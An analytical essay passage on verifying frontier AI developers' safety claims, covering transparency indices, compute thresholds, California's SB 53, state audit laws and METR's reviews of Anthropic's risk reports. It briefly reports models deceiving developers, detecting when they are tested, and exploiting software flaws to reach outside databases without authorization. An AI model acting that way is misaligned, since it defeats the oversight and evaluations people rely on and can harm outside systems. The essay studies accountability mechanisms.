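| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Part of the fall reflects a harder test, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, and in 2025 only 30% did. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. These reversals strengthen the case for a legal duty to disclose, since a company can stop voluntary disclosure whenever it likes.

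The 2025 index also shows why disclosure needs outside checks. Most companies reported tests of their models' abilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that the companies often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. They also found that only some companies let third parties test a model before release.

### Which companies the rules should cover

A disclosure law must specify who has to disclose. Legislators usually set a threshold, such as a number of employees or an amount of training compute, above which the duties apply. Bommasani and colleagues compare four kinds of threshold, based on the company's size, the model's cost, its performance in tests, and its effects in the world. They reject company size because small firms can build powerful models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown.

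The report also considers whether anyone outside the company can measure the quantity, a property it calls "external verifiability". It cites New York's experience with an earlier AI policy as a warning that a rule may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it covers them. Outsiders may be able to repeat a risk test, but they may need to monitor the computers to check training compute, and they may be unable to tell how much training data was used without access to it.

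Compute does fairly well on these practical grounds, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and the operator of a data centre may be able to confirm it. It does much worse as a measure of danger. Better algorithms make a fixed threshold out of date, just as they do a treaty limit. Developers now also improve a model's answers by using more compute after training, which the training total doesn't include. Nor does the total indicate who will use the model. The group therefore concludes that if legislators use compute at all, it may work best as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, wrote that the group called compute thresholds potentially the "most attractive option", but the group ranked them first only among measures of cost.

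This partly supports Newsom's objection to SB 1047, but the alternatives are harder to apply. Test results and real-world effects are closer to what legislators care about. However, nobody knows them until after training or release, which is too late for rules about how to train the model. Experts also disagree about which tests to trust. The group accepts that no single measure is adequate and asks legislators to make thresholds easy to update or replace.

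### Objections to the draft

Some commenters found the comparison with tobacco unfair because AI companies publish safety reports, release model weights and invite outsiders to attack their systems, while cigarette makers did nothing similar. The group replies that it does not assume the same motives, and that "only time" will show whether the companies' promises lead to real accountability. The objection has merit, because several AI developers have published evidence of deceptive behaviour by their own models. But the argument for verification holds even if companies are honest, as long as they sometimes have a financial reason to interpret their own results favourably.

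Other commenters said that third-party evaluation was too immature to rely on, with few standards and poor access to models. The group largely agrees, calling current methods "nascent and ad hoc". It also reports that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a test may understate the harm they could do in use. The group hopes that government testing institutes and agreement within the industry will produce better standards. For now, an independent evaluator can confirm that a model passed a test without knowing whether passing means the model is safe.

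A third criticism, which the group takes from academic work, is that disclosure can become "transparency washing", where companies publish documents but change nothing else. The group answers that governments, journalists and researchers can use public information to press for change, especially if officials plan in advance how to act on it. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what should happen after a breach. The group acknowledges that transparency does not guarantee accountability or compensation, and it proposes no penalties. California took up that question in a later law, SB 53.

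### How a company differs from a rival state

A state has powers over a company that neither superpower had over the other. The Soviet Union could refuse inspections or leave the INF Treaty, but a company cannot withdraw from a law. Legislators can order it to open its records, courts can compel it to produce documents, as they did with the tobacco companies' internal papers, and prosecutors can seek fines or criminal penalties. Governments can also protect an employee who reports a violation, whereas a Soviet officer who revealed a hidden missile would have been a traitor at home. Verification can therefore begin with less trust, because a legislature can impose inspections on a company that objects.

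Other differences favour the treaty. American inspectors had good reason to look hard for Soviet missiles, while a state may not want to find fault with an industry that brings it jobs and tax revenue. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Both superpowers also understood what they were inspecting because they built missiles themselves, while several commenters doubted that California had enough technical expertise to regulate AI. Courts also usually act after the harm is done, and the tobacco settlement came more than thirty years after the first warning label.

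The federal government can also override a state's law. Weaker federal rules on tobacco displaced stronger state efforts, and state AI laws faced a similar threat when the working group finished its work. The governor's announcement, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), attacked a spending bill backed by President Donald Trump that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

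## From the report to law: SB 53, audits and outside reviews of AI companies

California's legislature acted on the working group's advice within three months. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, had already introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, which the Senate passed in May 2025. In July he rewrote it to incorporate the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

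### What SB 53 took from the report

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. All such developers must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents. Most other duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The working group had advised against a test based on company size. The revenue test spares small firms much paperwork, but it also exempts a small firm with a dangerous model from most of the law.

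| The working group's proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds that are easy to update | A state agency recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them |
| Disclosure of risks, safeguards, security and tests | Large developers publish a frontier AI framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments |
| Disclosure of training data | Absent, though an earlier California law covers generative AI |
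| Safe harbor for outside researchers | Absent |
| Protection for staff who report dangers as well as crimes | Covers employees who work on safety risks, but not contractors |
| Reports of harm to the government | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the public can report them too |
| No penalties proposed | Up to $1 million per violation |

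A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul in 2024 faced no legal penalty for ignoring them, but California law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

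Only the attorney general can sue. For a company that barely counts as large, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

The whistleblower rules settle a matter the working group had left aside by barring developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. But most of a company's staff are not covered employees, and an engineer outside the safety teams might be the one who notices the problem.

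SB 53's largest omission is a requirement for outside checks. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks and how far they took part in assessing each new model, but a developer that uses none can comply by saying so. The July version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the version the legislature passed in September did not include that requirement.

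### Whether the law verifies anything

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that SB 53 would be inadequate as a model for federal law. Its first complaint was that the law "lacks verification". Companies must keep their commitments, but no official has the job of checking that they do. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI expected it to reach only fairly egregious cases.

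ARI's second complaint was that a company can write a framework that commits it to almost nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version. The law also doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found in a model already in use. ARI quotes Newsom himself as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

A year later the Carnegie Endowment published a more favourable account, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It argues that the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while it "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". The main purpose is to produce evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. The report describes SB 53 as a first step and asks California to improve the supply of competent outside evaluators, the information the government receives about serious incidents,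 and the state's readiness for AI that fully automates AI research.

The two accounts are closer than their wording suggests. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the attorney general can sue over a materially false statement. But nearly everything the state receives comes from the companies, and it gets evidence they do not control only when an employee or a member of the public comes forward. ARI is right that this is not systematic, and the Carnegie report concedes much of the point by calling for more evaluators.

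The Carnegie report also partly assesses its authors' own design. Scott Singer, its lead writer, helped to write the California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of the California report's three leaders. According to the author notes, Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic. Michael Chen, another author, is now at the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. According to the notes, they worked on the Carnegie report before these moves, and nothing in the notes suggests that a future employer influenced it. The moves do show that companies, regulators and would-be evaluators recruit from the same small pool.

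The public can learn little about how the law worked in its first year, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first anonymized summary is not due until January 2027. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues still listed how to sort incident reports among the choices California faced. They also describe models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Companies may not have to report such intrusions, because much of the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on whether someone was killed or injured.

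### Audits arrive in 2026

Other states began to fill the gap. ARI noted in 2025 that legislators from both parties in Illinois and Michigan had introduced bills with third-party audits. Illinois enacted its version, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

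An annual audit addresses ARI's main objection because it takes place whether or not anyone suspects a breach. Its value depends on the standards the auditor applies. Financial auditors use accounting standards that the audited company did not write. AI has few comparable standards, so an auditor may be able to confirm only that a company kept the promises it chose to make.

Two California measures deal with AI auditors. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations, private bodies that the state designates to assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. Neither measure requires developers to undergo an audit.

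The argument for starting with a voluntary scheme is that requiring companies to hire auditors achieves little while hardly anyone is qualified to do the work. The risk is that a voluntary scheme attracts the companies that need it least. An early version of SB 813 would have addressed this by giving certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. That would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer, but also to look for a lenient certifier, and it would have left injured people worse off if the certifier was wrong.

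### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has already let outsiders examine its internal evidence. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed the company's reports on its own risks, starting with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). After that first review, METR said its own practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

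In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to support it. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR instead relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field since its release. Outside reviewers with nothing at stake are good at catching this kind of error, which a company's own reviewers can easily miss.

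METR's next review, published on 20 October, concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, without the data behind it, and Anthropic could veto or redact anything they wrote. Anthropic removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

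The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

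An assessment that METR published on 5 November went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and analysed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

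Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but METR gave this very little weight.

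METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this extra computing power cuts AI's share to below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute is different from computing power for experiments. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of the bottlenecks.

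The estimate matters because Anthropic had set itself a threshold close to it. Its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that it had already exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

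In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted text, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), saying she thought the company had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

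### Who chooses the verifier, and who edits the findings

Anthropic chose METR under a policy that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in September 2026. He committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that by October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

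METR is fairly independent financially. It took no payment for the November assessment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. In August it announced that it had received about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. Its dependence on companies for access is a greater weakness. An evaluator without access to a company has no internal evidence to review, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

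The blogger SE Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that such an arrangement could not work. Gyges said that METR had too few staff, its people were too close socially to those they reviewed, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

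The November findings partly rebut the charge about closeness, because METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic and told readers that the company's public wording had understated the pace. But they don't address the charge about authority. Unlike a bank, which cannot cancel part of its supervisor's examination, Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the work. The check covered how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it.

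Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from the public report. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe and regretted that readers had to rely so heavily on its judgement.

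Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since a safety review that helped competitors accelerate would defeat part of its purpose. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and only METR and Anthropic can judge whether it justifies each redaction. Treaty inspectors kept secrets too, but they reported their measurements to a government that could act on them, whereas METR reports to the public, which gets the conclusion without most of the measurements.

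SB 53 would not have changed this. It lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but thought Congress should see the full assessment. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal for a subpoena, so that the decision would not be left to the company.
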